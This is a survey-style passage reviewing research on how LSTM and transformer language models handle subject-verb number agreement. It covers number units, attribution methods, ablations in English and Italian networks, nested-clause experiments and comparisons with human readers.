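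Their description fits an earlier version of the calculation much better. Murdoch and his colleagues had always put the bias term first when dividing a tanh or σ, which attributes more of the output to it, as in the example above. With that rule, accuracy without the bias terms was only 14.8% for SS and 14.3% for SP. Jumelet and colleagues noticed how much the rule mattered only after the paper had been reviewed, and then switched to averaging over all orders. Singular verbs depend more on the bias terms under both rules. But changing the rule moved the SS figure by 58 points for the same network, so the method shows the direction of the asymmetry much more reliably than its size.

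The singular default is unexpected, because the plural forms of the test verbs are more than five times as frequent in the training text as the singular ones. The output constants are accordingly higher on average for plural verbs, but the bias terms inside the two LSTM layers override them and produce the singular default. This may be because many occurrences of a form like "greet" are infinitives, which the network can often predict from a preceding word such as "to". The overall frequency of "greet" would then be a poor guide to what usually follows "the boy near the car".

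For gender, the network's default is the more frequent pronoun. Jumelet and colleagues tested openings such as "The father likes the woman, because", where the next word could be "he" or "she". The bias terms alone always favoured "he", which is nearly four times as frequent as "she" in the training text. The output constant is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she", which alone makes "he" about five times as likely. The network still preferred "she" in 98.8% of sentences when both people were unambiguously female, but it preferred "he" in 84.6% when both had jobs that are only stereotypically female, such as nurse or housekeeper.

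### Following number along paths

Lu and colleagues asked how the subject's number reaches the verb. For a sentence with the singular subject "boy", they define the agreement score as

$$q = s(\text{greets}) - s(\text{greet}),$$

where *s* is the score that the network gives a word before converting scores into probabilities. For a plural subject, the two verbs change places, so a positive *q* always means that the network prefers the right form.

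To isolate number from the rest of the noun's meaning, they take the network's vectors for the two forms and find the point halfway between them:

$$w^0 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(w_{\text{boy}} + w_{\text{boys}}).$$

They treat this point as a version of the noun without number, although it corresponds to no English word. The influence of the singular is then the change in *q* as the input moves from the midpoint to "boy". They calculate it by averaging the gradient of *q*, its rate of change, along the line between the two points:

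$$q(w_{\text{boy}}) - q(w^0) = (w_{\text{boy}} - w^0) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla q\big(w^0 + \alpha\,(w_{\text{boy}} - w^0)\big)\, d\alpha.$$

The chain rule divides this influence into paths. Suppose an input *x* affects *y* = 3*a* + *b* in two ways, through *a* = 2*x* and *b* = −*x*. The path through *a* contributes 3 × 2 = 6 for every unit of *x*, the path through *b* contributes −1, and the total is 5. In the LSTM, a path is a chain of gates, candidates, cell states and outputs from the subject to the verb. Lu and colleagues multiply the rates of change along each path and add the products to get the total.

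One path had the most positive influence on average in every type of sentence:

1. The subject's vector changes the candidate value in the first layer.
2. The change enters the first layer's cell state and reaches its output.
3. At the same word, that output changes the second layer's candidate value.
4. The change enters the second layer's cell state, which passes it from word to word.
5. Just before the verb, the second layer's output passes it to the verb scores.

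Number thus enters the second layer's storage at the subject and stays there until the verb, as it should if the number units work in the way Lakretz and colleagues described. The path passes through none of the gates, but it depends on them. In the direct connection from one cell state to the next, the rate of change equals the forget gate:

$$\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial c_{t-1}} = f_t.$$

Units that keep their forget gates open should therefore stand out when the path is divided by unit. Lu and colleagues did this for the second layer's cell states and found that units 776 and 988, the pair that ablation had identified, consistently had the most influence.

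When no words separate the subject from the verb, there are 16 paths, and the main one carries 47% of the positive influence for singular subjects and 33% for plural ones. In NounPP sentences there are 6,946 paths, and the main one carries 10% for singular subjects and 5% for plural ones. Those shares are about 700 and 350 times what each path would carry if all were equal, but at least 90% of the positive influence in these sentences still travels through other paths. Lu and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe number agreement as "concentrated primarily on a single path".

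The main path is also less dominant with plural subjects. In plural NounPP sentences, it had more influence than a randomly chosen path in 91% to 92% of comparisons. On average, around 600 paths therefore had more influence than it did, although a minority of sentences in which it ranked very low could account for much of that average.

### The attractor as a competitor

Lu and colleagues argue that an attractor causes errors by adding a signal in the opposite direction to the subject's, rather than by erasing the subject's number. They measured the influence of the intervening noun's number as they had the subject's, and found that its main path had the same form. Singular attractors pushed the network towards the wrong verb in 94% of PS sentences, and plural attractors did so in 77% of SP sentences. When the intervening noun had the same number as the subject, it usually pushed towards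 the right verb, although grammatically it should have no effect.

The subject's main path carried 10% of the subject's positive influence in both SS and SP sentences, and 5% in both PS and PP, so its share was the same with an attractor as without one. Lu and colleagues conclude that attractors do not weaken the subject's contribution. This does not follow from the shares, which would also stay the same if an attractor halved the subject's influence along every path. The absolute size of the influence would answer the question, but Lu and colleagues do not report it.

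Part of the competition takes place inside the long-range units. In SP sentences, the attractor's influence was more negative through unit 776 than through 94% of the other units in the layer, and through unit 988 than through 85%. These units' gates evidently let in a little information about the attractor's number. This is compatible with Lakretz and colleagues' impression that these units hold the right number even when the network makes a mistake, since a small influence from the attractor can weaken a stored value without reversing it.

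*Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) found similar signs of competition in the same network with another method, layer-wise relevance propagation. This method works backwards from the difference between the two verb scores, dividing each sum among its inputs in proportion to what they added. In most types of sentence, the subject had more relevance than the other noun when the network chose the right verb. The two nouns' relevance was closer when it chose the wrong one.

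### Blocking the nouns

The best evidence for competition comes from an experiment in which Lu and colleagues altered the network's states. To block a noun's main path, they fixed both layers' candidate values at that word to their averages over all sentences. They used averages because gates set to zero would not work. To keep only certain paths, they fixed the gates as well as the candidate values at every word except the chosen nouns. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

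| What remains | SS | SP | PS | PP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 95 | 74 | 80 | 97 |
| All but the intervening noun's path | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| All but the subject's path | 77 | 36 | 24 | 66 |
| All but both nouns' paths | 66 | 64 | 34 | 39 |
| Only the subject's path | 71 | 75 | 69 | 68 |
| Only both nouns' paths | 93 | 64 | 40 | 76 |

Blocking the attractor reduced the error rate from 26% to 6% in SP sentences and from 20% to 8% in PS sentences. Most of the errors caused by attractors therefore depend on the cells' input at the attractor, and the subject's number is still available without that input. Blocking the attractor also lowered accuracy in PP sentences, where the second plural noun had been helping. When the subject was blocked instead, the network chose the verb form that matched the attractor in 64% of SP sentences and 76% of PS sentences.

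The errors that remain without the attractor's input must have another source, perhaps the poorly encoded subjects that Giulianelli and colleagues found. Poor encoding is also consistent with the competition account, since an attractor can more easily outweigh a weak subject signal.

The subject's path is much less adequate on its own, with accuracy averaging 70%, compared with 87% for the whole network. This hardly supports the claim by Lu and colleagues that such a path is enough to maintain performance. Part of the loss probably comes from fixing the gates at their average over singular and plural subjects, which leaves the singular unit's input gate half open for both.

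The experiment also doesn't isolate the paths it is meant to test, because fixing the candidates at "cars" blocks every path through them, including any that began at the subject. It also removes whatever else "cars" would have added there, such as its meaning. The result is therefore better evidence for a point where the interference enters than for the route it takes.

The unmodified network's accuracy on SP sentences was 74% in this study, compared with 87.2% in the ablation study. Lu and colleagues do not explain the gap. One possible reason is that the studies used different starting states. In *diagNNose*, a paper on a software library for such analyses, Jumelet (2020) notes that LSTM language models do better when they start from the states left by a full stop and an end-of-sentence marker than from zeros. His own run of the network reproduced the 87.2%.

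### A singular default and a plural fallback

The singular default seems to conflict with the suggestion by Lakretz and colleagues that the network does worse on SP than on PS sentences because it falls back on the more frequent plural form. The output constants do favour the more frequent plural. In SP sentences, the subject's part of the score favours the right verb 99.3% of the time without these constants and only 90.3% with them. But the bias terms inside the network favour the singular more strongly, so the combined default is singular.

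The blocking experiment supports this. When the main paths from both nouns were blocked, the network chose the singular verb in 61% to 66% of NounPP sentences in every condition, and in 61% to 70% when an adverb followed the second noun. After the ablations, too, the network favours the singular, if anything. SP sentences are still harder, but the proposed explanation is probably wrong.

A singular default can itself make SP sentences harder. A singular subject needs to add little, because the default already favours the right verb, whereas a plural subject has to overcome it. Training would therefore encourage a stronger signal from plural nouns, and if attractors share some of that strength, plural attractors will do more harm than singular ones. With invented numbers, let positive values favour the singular verb and let the default be +1.0:

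| Condition | Default | Subject | Attractor | Total | Margin for the right verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP | +1.0 | +0.3 | −0.9 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| PS | +1.0 | −2.2 | +0.1 | −1.1 | 1.1 |

Here the default is singular, yet the singular subject has the smaller margin. The order would reverse if the plural subject contributed −1.6 and the plural attractor −0.3, giving margins of 1.0 for SP and 0.5 for PS. A singular default is thus compatible with either order. The Italian networks have a singular default and do better on SP sentences. Lakretz and colleagues note in their paper on these networks that people, by contrast, tend to make more errors with plural attractors in English, Italian, Spanish, French and Russian.

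This explanation remains untested in the English network. It requires plural attractors to have a stronger effect than singular ones, and the published path results give the direction of the effect but not its size. An experimenter could easily measure the default by replacing both nouns with their number-neutral midpoints and checking which verb the network gives the higher probability, but neither group reports such a test.

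Lu and colleagues propose a plural default of their own. They noticed that the main path's share is about twice as large for singular subjects as for plural ones, and suggest that plural subjects need less concentrated influence because plural verbs are more frequent. But a path's share shows only how the influence is distributed, so a plural subject could have more influence in total and spread it over more paths.

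Their measure also cannot detect a default, because it compares each noun with a midpoint and the default is the same in both. Suppose the network favours "greets" by 3 after "boy", by 1 at the midpoint, and by −1 after "boys". The influence of number is then 2 in both directions, because the subtraction removes the default of 1. Contextual decomposition uses no midpoint and assigns the default to the bias terms. This is one reason the path study found units 776 and 988 influential for both numbers, while the decomposition found a large difference between singular and plural.

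The asymmetry may not be typical of LSTMs. For *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (2021), Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues trained new English and Dutch LSTMs with the same layout as the Gulordava network and applied generalised contextual decomposition to them. The table compares the networks' accuracy with how often the subject contributed more to the right verb form than to the wrong one.

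| New LSTM | SP accuracy | SP contribution | PS accuracy | PS contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 54.8% | 94.0% | 93.3% | 54.6% |
| Dutch | 94.7% | 48.3% | 98.5% | 70.0% |

In the new English network, singular subjects contributed to the right verb far more reliably than plural ones, whereas in the Gulordava network subjects of both numbers almost always did. Yet the new network made many more errors on singular subjects, which shows that a network's output can favour one number while the subject's measured contribution favours the other. Kersten and colleagues say that all their models performed well on both numbers, but an accuracy of 54.8% is close to guessing. They leave the cause of the uneven contributions open.

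### Contributions and causes

In both methods, the parts add up to a real quantity. Lu and colleagues start from the difference between running the network with the noun and running it with the midpoint. This difference is a causal effect of changing the input, even if the midpoint is an unusual input that did not appear in training. The division into paths is weaker evidence, because no run of the network corresponds to a single path. If two paths partly cancel, or if one matters only because another has opened a gate, the influence assigned to each path does not predict the effect of blocking it.

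Contextual decomposition has the same problem. It computes the "subject only" score by selecting part of the network's score for the whole sentence, with the gates at the values that the whole sentence gave them. Jumelet and colleagues infer "a strong causal relation" between plural subjects and verbs from these selected scores, but showing one would require an experiment on the network itself. The calculation is also approximate because, as Jumelet points out, the number of steps needed to compute exact Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

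The results from relevance propagation show how hard it can be to interpret contributions. Hao found that "the" often received at least as much relevance as the noun after it, although "the" does not mark number in English. In sentences with a prepositional phrase, the network chose the right verb 84% of the time, but the subject had the highest relevance of any word in only 32% of them. When Hao wrote the first word of these sentences in lower case, accuracy fell from 84% to 65%. He suggests that the capital letter helps the network guess which noun is the subject, because "The" occurs almost only at the start of a sentence. A high relevance score for "The" would be consistent with this positional shortcut.

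Tracing every path is also impractical in larger models. In *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) estimate that there are at least 10¹¹ paths when BERT's attention heads are included. They instead search step by step for one strong route per word, which may not be the strongest. Attractors again opposed the subject in the sentences they show. When they kept only the parts of BERT's layers on routes with positive influence and set the rest to zero, the model chose the right verb in 96% of sentences with an object relative clause, the same as the full model. With random routes of the same size, it chose the right verb in 55%.

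Neither method, as applied to the LSTM, tests how the network controls when the stored number is protected. If unit 1150 sets the number units' gates correctly, it should do so equally for "boy" and "boys". Its output would then hardly change between the midpoint and either noun, so the paths through it would have almost no measured influence, even if the main path depended on it at every word.

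## Twenty Italian networks and the test on nested clauses

Nearly every result so far comes from one trained English network, and its pair of number units could be an accident of training. Lakretz and colleagues repeated the search in 20 Italian networks and found that a handful of units carry the subject's number in almost all of them. They reasoned that a network with so few number units should fail when it has to store the numbers of two distant subjects at once. The networks did fail on one of the two verbs, and Italian speakers also had trouble with that verb, though less than the networks did. Later studies found the same failure in transformers, so it is weaker evidence for the number units than it first appeared.

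### A second language and nineteen more networks

One of the 20 networks is the Italian one that Gulordava's group released. Lakretz and colleagues trained the other 19 on the same 80 million words of Italian Wikipedia with the same settings, changing only the random starting weights. All 20 have the same architecture as the English network.

Italian has some advantages over English for studying number agreement. Its plural verbs differ from the infinitive, as in "amano" (love) and "amare" (to love), while English uses "love" for both. Italian adjectives agree with nouns in gender, so researchers can use the same method to look for gender units. The released Italian network also performs better on nested clauses than the English one. But Italian articles mark number too, as in "il ragazzo" (the boy) and "i ragazzi" (the boys), so the network gets the subject's number from both the article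 and the noun, which may make the task easier.

Lakretz and colleagues first removed each unit separately and tested the network on Italian NounPP sentences such as "il ragazzo accanto alla donna conosce" (the boy next to the woman knows). In the released network, removing unit 815 in the second layer did the most harm. Accuracy fell from 94% to 75% in the PS condition but only from 98% to 95% in the SP condition. Removing the plural unit in English had a much larger effect. Removing a single unit did not bring accuracy down to chance in any of the 20 networks.

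Lakretz and colleagues express the effects as z-scores, measured from the average effect of removing one unit. Unit 815 scores −30.1 in SP and −27.1 in PS. The SP score reflects a loss of only three points, and is so large because removing any other unit changes almost nothing there. Removing the unit with the next-largest effect in SP, which scores −6.8, causes a loss of less than one point. In PS, three more units had clear effects, with scores of −18.0, −7.9 and −7.4, or losses of roughly 13, 6 and 5 points.

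### Removing the top units together

Since no single unit was decisive, Lakretz and colleagues removed several at once, using a procedure called top-k ablation:

1. Remove each of the 1,300 units on its own and record the accuracy.
2. Rank the units by how much accuracy fell without them.
3. Remove the top unit, then the top two together, and so on up to the top ten, repeating the agreement test each time.

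In the PS condition, every network fell to chance accuracy after losing fewer than four units, and the average across all 20 networks fell to chance after two. With more units removed, the average fell to about 10%.

The 10% accuracy is more informative than the 50%, because a network that had lost the subject's number and was guessing would also score near 50%. These networks instead chose the singular verb in about nine out of ten sentences with a plural subject and a singular attractor. Accuracy was higher in the SP condition than in PS in all 20 networks, so they were not simply matching the verb to the attractor, which would have lowered accuracy equally in both conditions. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that every network had a default preference for the singular, as Jumelet and colleagues had found in the English network.

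This default makes it harder to count the units that encode the plural. If the network leans towards the singular, an accuracy of 50% in PS means that the remaining information about plural subjects still outweighs the default in half the sentences. Accuracy continued to fall after the second unit, so units further down the ranking must also have contributed. Lakretz and colleagues put the share of units that encode the plural at less than 0.2%, or two in 1,300, but this depends on taking chance level as the threshold. The real share is probably somewhat higher, though it would still be small, since ten units are less than 0.8% of the network.

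The output weights support an estimate of about four number units in the released network. Lakretz and colleagues multiplied each unit's weights to the verbs by the unit's average activity just before the verb. Only the first four units in the PS ranking clearly separated singular from plural verbs. Averaged over all the networks, a unit's effect on the verb also declined steadily with its rank.

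In longer sentences with a nested clause, the second-ranked unit carried the plural less reliably than the first, and the article before the attractor disturbed it. The third-ranked unit showed no long-range storage of number.

### One unit for both numbers

In 19 of the 20 networks, the gates and cell state of the top-ranked unit behave much like those of the English number units. Lakretz and colleagues do not explain what the remaining network does instead.

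The 19 networks encode number in two ways. In seven of them, including the released one, the top unit is "bi-polar", meaning it stores singular and plural with opposite signs. Unit 815 is positive after a plural subject and negative after a singular one. In the other 12, the top unit is "uni-polar", like the two English units, and the examples that Lakretz and colleagues show all respond to plural subjects.

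A plural unit is enough on its own if the network has a singular default. In this invented example, positive values favour the singular verb:

| | Default | Plural unit | Total | Verb chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular subject | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 | singular |
| Plural subject | +1.0 | −2.5 | −1.5 | plural |
| Plural subject, unit set to zero | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 | singular |

For this unit, zero represents a singular subject. Setting the unit to zero therefore makes the network treat every subject as singular, which sharply lowers accuracy in PS and hardly affects SP. For a bi-polar unit, zero lies between the singular and plural values, so setting it to zero erases the number and the network falls back on its default. Both codes can produce accuracies far below chance in PS, so the ablation results alone are not enough to distinguish them.

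Training therefore does not always produce the English arrangement, with one unit for the singular and another for the plural. A small number of units with well-timed gates does recur across the networks. Lakretz and colleagues suspect that the gates encourage this. Each gate in an LSTM acts directly on the stored value of a single unit, so a simple property like number is easiest to protect if one unit holds it. They leave testing this idea, by comparing networks with and without gates, to future work.

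Lakretz and colleagues did not look for syntax units in Italian, so the replication covers how the networks store number but not how they control their gates.

### Gender

The test sentences for gender had an adjective after the verb, as in "il ragazzo accanto alla donna è basso" (the boy next to the woman is short). The adjective must be masculine to agree with the subject, "ragazzo". The attractor, "donna", differs from the subject in gender instead of number.

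Removing the top-ranked unit alone sharply reduced the average accuracy of the 20 networks. Removing the top three reduced it to 56% for masculine subjects with a feminine attractor and 52% for feminine subjects with a masculine one. In the released network, the main gender unit is unit 1100. It is positive for feminine subjects and negative for masculine ones, and it keeps its value past the attractor. The network stores the subject's number in a different unit, 815.

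Removing more gender units did not push accuracy below chance for either gender, so Lakretz and colleagues found no default like the one for number. The French networks of Sukumaran and colleagues seemed to have a masculine default. The difference may come from the languages or the test sentences, but in both languages a few units carry much of the gender information.

### Two subjects waiting at once

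If one or two units store the number of a distant subject, the network can track only one such subject at a time. Lakretz and colleagues therefore predicted trouble with sentences such as "the boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters". The outer subject, "boy", goes with "knows", and the inner subject, "farmer", goes with "watches". Other nouns separate each subject from its verb, so the network has to store both subjects' numbers at once.

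| After the words | Subjects still waiting | Long-range units hold | Short-range units hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy | boy | singular, from "boy" | singular, from "boy" |
| that the farmer | boy, farmer | singular, from "boy" | singular, from "farmer" |
| near the fathers | boy, farmer | singular, from "boy" | plural, from "fathers" |

In this account, no unit stores the number of "farmer" when the network has to predict "watches". The long-range units store the number of "boy", and the short-range units now store the number of "fathers". The network may still choose "watches", but only because "boy" is also singular.

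The failure shows up if "boy" becomes "boys". In "the boys that the farmer near the fathers watches know the daughters", the long-range units hold the plural of "boys" and the short-range units hold the plural of "fathers". Both favour "watch" over the correct "watches", so the network should do worse than guessing.

The same reasoning applies to all eight combinations of singular and plural. The letters stand for the outer subject, the inner subject and the attractor, in that order. The table concerns the inner verb.

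| Condition | Correct inner verb | Long-range units | Short-range units | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSS | singular | singular | singular | right |
| SSP | singular | singular | plural | contested |
| SPS | plural | singular | singular | wrong |
| SPP | plural | singular | plural | contested |
| PSS | singular | plural | singular | contested |
| PSP | singular | plural | plural | wrong |
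| PPS | plural | plural | singular | contested |
| PPP | plural | plural | plural | right |

Lakretz and colleagues published a less detailed prediction. They expected poor performance on the inner verb, mainly where the two subjects differ in number. Their account also implies that the network should cope in two situations. If the inner verb directly follows its subject, as in "the boys that the farmer watches know", the short-range units can supply the number of "farmer". If the first verb comes before the second subject, as in "the boy says that the farmer near the fathers watches", the long-range units are free again by the time they are needed.

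### Four types of sentence

Lakretz and colleagues tested this with four types of Italian sentence, each containing two subject–verb pairs. The pairs either follow one another or are nested, and the inner subject is either next to its verb or separated from it by a phrase. In sentences where the pairs follow one another, "inner" refers to the clause after "says that".

| Type | Translated example | Prediction for the inner verb |
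|---|---|---|
| Short-Successive | the son says that the boy loves | good |
| Long-Successive | the son says that the friend next to the boy knows | good |
| Short-Nested | the son that the boy observes avoids | none |
| Long-Nested | the son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids | poor |

The successive sentences are a good control because, up to the inner verb, they differ from the nested ones only by the word "says". Any difference in accuracy must therefore come from the structure, not the length or the nouns. Lakretz and colleagues generated 4,096 sentences of each type and varied the number of every noun. Their main analysis uses plural attractors because people in earlier studies made more errors with them.

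The table gives the released network's results for sentences whose two subjects differ in number.

| Type | Outer verb | Inner verb |
|---|---|---|
| Short-Successive | not tested | almost no errors |
| Long-Successive | not tested | almost no errors |
| Short-Nested | better than chance | many errors, but better than chance |
| Long-Nested | better than chance | worse than chance |

The only result worse than chance occurs where the account predicts it. The inner verb was also harder than the outer one, although the outer subject is always further from its verb. A network whose memory simply faded with distance would do worse on the outer verb.

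Plots of unit 815 fit the explanation. In the successive sentences, its activity returns to about zero after "says" and then takes on the number of the second subject. In the nested sentences, it keeps the number of the outer subject until the outer verb, even when the inner subject and its verb have the opposite number.

These plots help answer whether the network merely carries forward the number of the first noun, which the English experiments left open. In successive sentences, the Italian network gets the second verb right even if the two subjects differ, so it does not simply reuse the first noun's number. It also does not always release the stored number at the next verb, because it keeps the number past the inner verb of a nested clause. It somehow distinguishes these cases, though perhaps only by whether "che" (that) follows a noun or a verb.

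The results for Short-Nested sentences are harder to explain. In NounPP sentences, the long-range units usually outweigh the short-range ones. Before the inner verb of a Short-Nested sentence, the long-range unit holds the wrong number and the short-range units hold the right one. The network is right more often than not, so something must shift the balance toward the short-range units inside the clause. Lakretz and colleagues made no prediction for this case and did not identify the cause.

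They also ran their ablations only on sentences with a single long dependency. A more direct test would remove the number unit while the network reads a Long-Nested sentence. If the outer subject's number, stored in that unit, causes the error on the inner verb, removing the unit should increase errors on the outer verb but reduce them on the inner one. The improvement should be clearest in PSP sentences, where the singular default favours the correct inner verb.

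### Too few units or too few examples

Nested clauses with two long dependencies are rare in writing and even rarer in speech, so the network might have failed simply because it had seen too few of them. Lakretz and colleagues reply that a comparison with people is still fair, because people rarely encounter such clauses either. The Italian corpus has about 80 million words, while children hear fewer than 30 million in their first three years, by one estimate.

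Comparing the network's experience with a person's doesn't show whether more examples would have helped it. An experiment with an artificial language gives some evidence. In *Can RNNs Learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?* (2021), Lakretz and five colleagues trained recurrent networks on sentences nested up to five levels deep. The networks failed on sentences nested more deeply than those in their training text, so they had learned to handle nesting up to a limit but had not learned a rule that works at any depth.

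The limit therefore depends at least partly on the training text. The Italian networks may have only one reliable place to store a distant subject's number because Wikipedia so seldom requires a second, not because LSTMs cannot have more. This explanation fits the account of the number units reasonably well, since it would account for why training produced so few of them. But if it is right, the failure on nested clauses is weak evidence about LSTMs in general.

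### Sixty-one Italian speakers

Lakretz and colleagues then asked whether people have the same difficulty. They tested 61 psychology students at the University of Milano-Bicocca, all native Italian speakers, on 540 sentences each. A third of the sentences were correct, a third had one verb in the wrong number, and a third were fillers, most with another kind of error or an odd meaning. The words appeared one at a time, each for a quarter of a second followed by a pause of the same length. Participants pressed a key when they noticed a violation and judged the whole sentence at the end.

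An error here means the participant missed a wrong verb. If people also keep number in a small, specialised store, they should miss more wrong verbs in the inner clause than in the outer one, especially when the inner dependency is long.

The first part of this prediction held. When the two subjects differed in number, people made more errors on both verbs of the nested sentences, and the increase was larger for the inner verb (p = 0.02 for Short-Nested and p = 0.008 for Long-Nested). Successive sentences were easy, as they were for the network.

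The second part did not hold. People made somewhat more errors on the inner verb when its subject was further away, but a difference in number between the two subjects did not add significantly more errors than in the short version. The network performed fairly well without the extra phrase but worse than chance with it. People stayed above chance on the inner verb of Long-Nested sentences, although only just (p = 0.028).

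The comparison with chance is less meaningful for people than for the network. The network chooses between two verb forms, so guessing gives 50%. People miss an error when they accept the sentence, and some accept more sentences than others. If participants ignored the inner verb, one who called 40% of all sentences correct would miss 40% of the violations and appear to be above chance, while one who called 70% correct would miss 70%. To separate attention from this tendency, the experimenters would have to subtract each person's false alarms on correct sentences. They report false alarms separately because they cannot tell which verb each one refers to.

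The relative difficulty of the verbs is a safer result, since a general habit of accepting sentences would affect the inner and outer verbs alike. People find the inner verb harder. This is compatible with a small store for number, but other theories of memory also predict it. In one, a verb triggers a search through recent nouns, and similar nouns compete. Lakretz and colleagues point out that a well-known computer model of this theory takes longer on the inner verb because it has to retrieve an extra word there.

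In *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?*, Lakretz, Dehaene and King (2020) consider sentences with one nested clause inside another. The long-range units should track the outermost subject and the short-range units the innermost, so errors should be most common at the middle verb. Networks trained on an artificial language did make the most errors there. English speakers often accept "the patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired met Jack", in which the middle verb is missing. This effect is related but different, because the speakers forget that a verb is due rather than choose its wrong form.

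### Transformers fail on the same verb

A transformer keeps a separate list of values for each word it has read, instead of compressing everything into one running memory, and can use all of these lists to predict the next word. The grammatical number of "farmer" should therefore still be available when the model has to predict "watches". If a shortage of storage units were the only reason LSTMs fail, transformers should not fail in the same way.

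In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) tested this with four sizes of GPT-2, which predicts the next word, and two of RoBERTa, which fills in missing words. On English Short-Nested sentences such as "the keys that the man holds are", the transformers were close to perfect on the inner verb, "holds". With three more words, in "the keys that the man near the cabinet holds are", they did worse than chance on that verb in some conditions. They stayed above chance on the outer verb, "are", which is further from its subject.

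The GPT-2 models fell below chance only in the PSP condition. RoBERTa fell below chance in both PSP and SPS, as did the English LSTM that the study included for comparison. The LSTM's long-range and short-range units should both hold the wrong number in these two conditions, so its result fits the account of the LSTM well.

Another result for the English LSTM fits the account less well. On Short-Nested sentences, the network made more errors on the outer verb than on the inner one, with error rates above 20% in every condition. In the account, the long-range units protect the outer subject's number, as they did in Italian. In English, either this protection is weaker across a clause that contains another verb, or the network often fails to link the second verb to the first subject.

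Knowledge of the number units led Lakretz and colleagues to look for an error that nobody had reported in this network, which is a real success for the method. But transformers, which were not known to have such units, made the same error, so the LSTM's error is weaker evidence that its number units are responsible. The cause could be something common to both kinds of model, such as the rarity of these sentences or the influence of two nouns with the same wrong number. Lakretz and colleagues raise the possibility that transformers use a similar strategy, and note that the mechanism in transformers was poorly understood at the time.

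Most of the English models made more errors with singular subjects, whereas the Italian LSTMs made more with plural ones. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that models default to the verb form without a special ending, which is the plural in English and the singular in Italian. Another possible explanation is that models prefer the more frequent verb form. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) studied ten training runs each of several small transformers. Early in training, these models preferred "is" to "are" but preferred the plural form of other verbs, in each case the more frequent form.

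The comparison with people is also weaker for transformers than for LSTMs. The 2022 study includes no new experiment with people, so it compares English models with speakers of Italian, a language that also marks number on articles. The study tested two Italian transformers, but they performed worse than chance even on the outer verb of Short-Nested sentences. Lakretz and colleagues attribute this to insufficient training and draw no further conclusions from these two models.

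### Giving models the same help as people

The Italian participants received instructions, practised on 40 sentences at the start of each session and learned after every sentence whether they had been right, while the language models received only the beginning of a sentence. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Lampinen tried to remove this inequality by putting a few example sentences before each test sentence. Lampinen tested two versions of Chinchilla, a large transformer, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

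With two examples, the smaller model did at least as well as people overall and better on the more complex nested sentences. The larger model did better than people on almost all the nested structures, and both models improved considerably with eight examples. Two examples provide less information than participants in earlier experiments received. The claim that transformers handle these sentences worse than people is therefore wrong, at least for large models given a few examples.

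Michaelov and Arnett cite the same experiment as evidence that even large models often fail at difficult grammatical tasks. The two descriptions are compatible because people also often fail at these tasks, so a model can outperform humans and still make many mistakes.

It is less clear why the examples help. They may signal that a rare kind of sentence is coming, so that the model predicts two verbs and tracks two subjects. They may also teach a shortcut, because the first verb in these sentences always agrees with the second noun and the second verb with the first noun. A model could copy that pattern without analyzing the structure. People could learn the same shortcut over hundreds of sentences with feedback, so this is not an objection to the comparison.

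None of this shows that the Italian LSTMs would improve in the same way. If their difficulty comes from having only one reliable store for number, a few example sentences beforehand would not give them a second one. If it comes from not expecting a nested clause, examples might help. Lakretz and colleagues gave the 20 networks each sentence without examples, but running Lampinen's test on them could show which explanation is right.

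Models also have trouble with nested clauses when the test does not involve verb forms. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) presents 360 sentences such as "the cat that the dog chased meowed", with 9,720 questions about who did what. All six models did worse as the nesting became deeper. They also relied more on plausibility, so the gap widened between their results on sensible sentences and on absurd ones with the same structure. People showed no such consistent trend, as plausibility helped them at some depths and hindered them at others. A model that chooses the right verb form with the help of examples may therefore understand the sentence less well than its choice suggests.

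According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), models reach or approach perfect scores on most grammatical contrasts when the test compares the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect sentence. Nested clauses are the exception, but people also perform close to chance on them.

### Errors with attractors in people and models

People and networks can make similar errors in one experiment without processing agreement in similar ways. Arehalli and Linzen (2020), in *Neural Language Models Capture Some, But Not All Agreement Attraction Effects*, used LSTMs to simulate six published experiments in which attractors interfered with people's processing of agreement. The networks reproduced the crucial human result in three of them. Arehalli and Linzen concluded that a general sequence predictor can explain some of these effects, but that others may require mechanisms more specific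 to language.

Transformers have a similarly mixed record. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) compares the predictions of eleven transformers with English speakers' reading times. People usually slow down at an ungrammatical verb, but they slow down less if an attractor matches it. They read "were" faster in "the key to the cabinets were rusty" than in "the key to the cabinet were rusty", although both are wrong. The attractor has this effect reliably only when the subject is singular and the sentence is ungrammatical.

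To get a comparable measure from a model, von der Malsburg and Padó computed the surprisal of the verb, which rises as its probability falls:

$$\text{surprisal} = -\log_2 P(\text{verb} \mid \text{preceding words}).$$

All eleven models showed the human effect when a prepositional phrase came between subject and verb. A plural attractor lowered the surprisal of the wrong plural verb by 2.4 bits on average, making that verb about five times as likely. Nine of the models also showed a smaller effect with plural subjects, which the reading experiments had not found in people.

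The second experiment used relative clauses in which the outer subject acts as the attractor for the inner verb, as in the Short-Nested sentences. People showed the same pattern as with prepositional phrases, but the models' results no longer matched one another, and no model reproduced the human asymmetries. Models therefore behave most like people on NounPP sentences, which most of the work on number units relies on. An explanation of how a model handles these sentences may not apply to a verb inside a nested clause.

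## Agreement neurons in transformer language models

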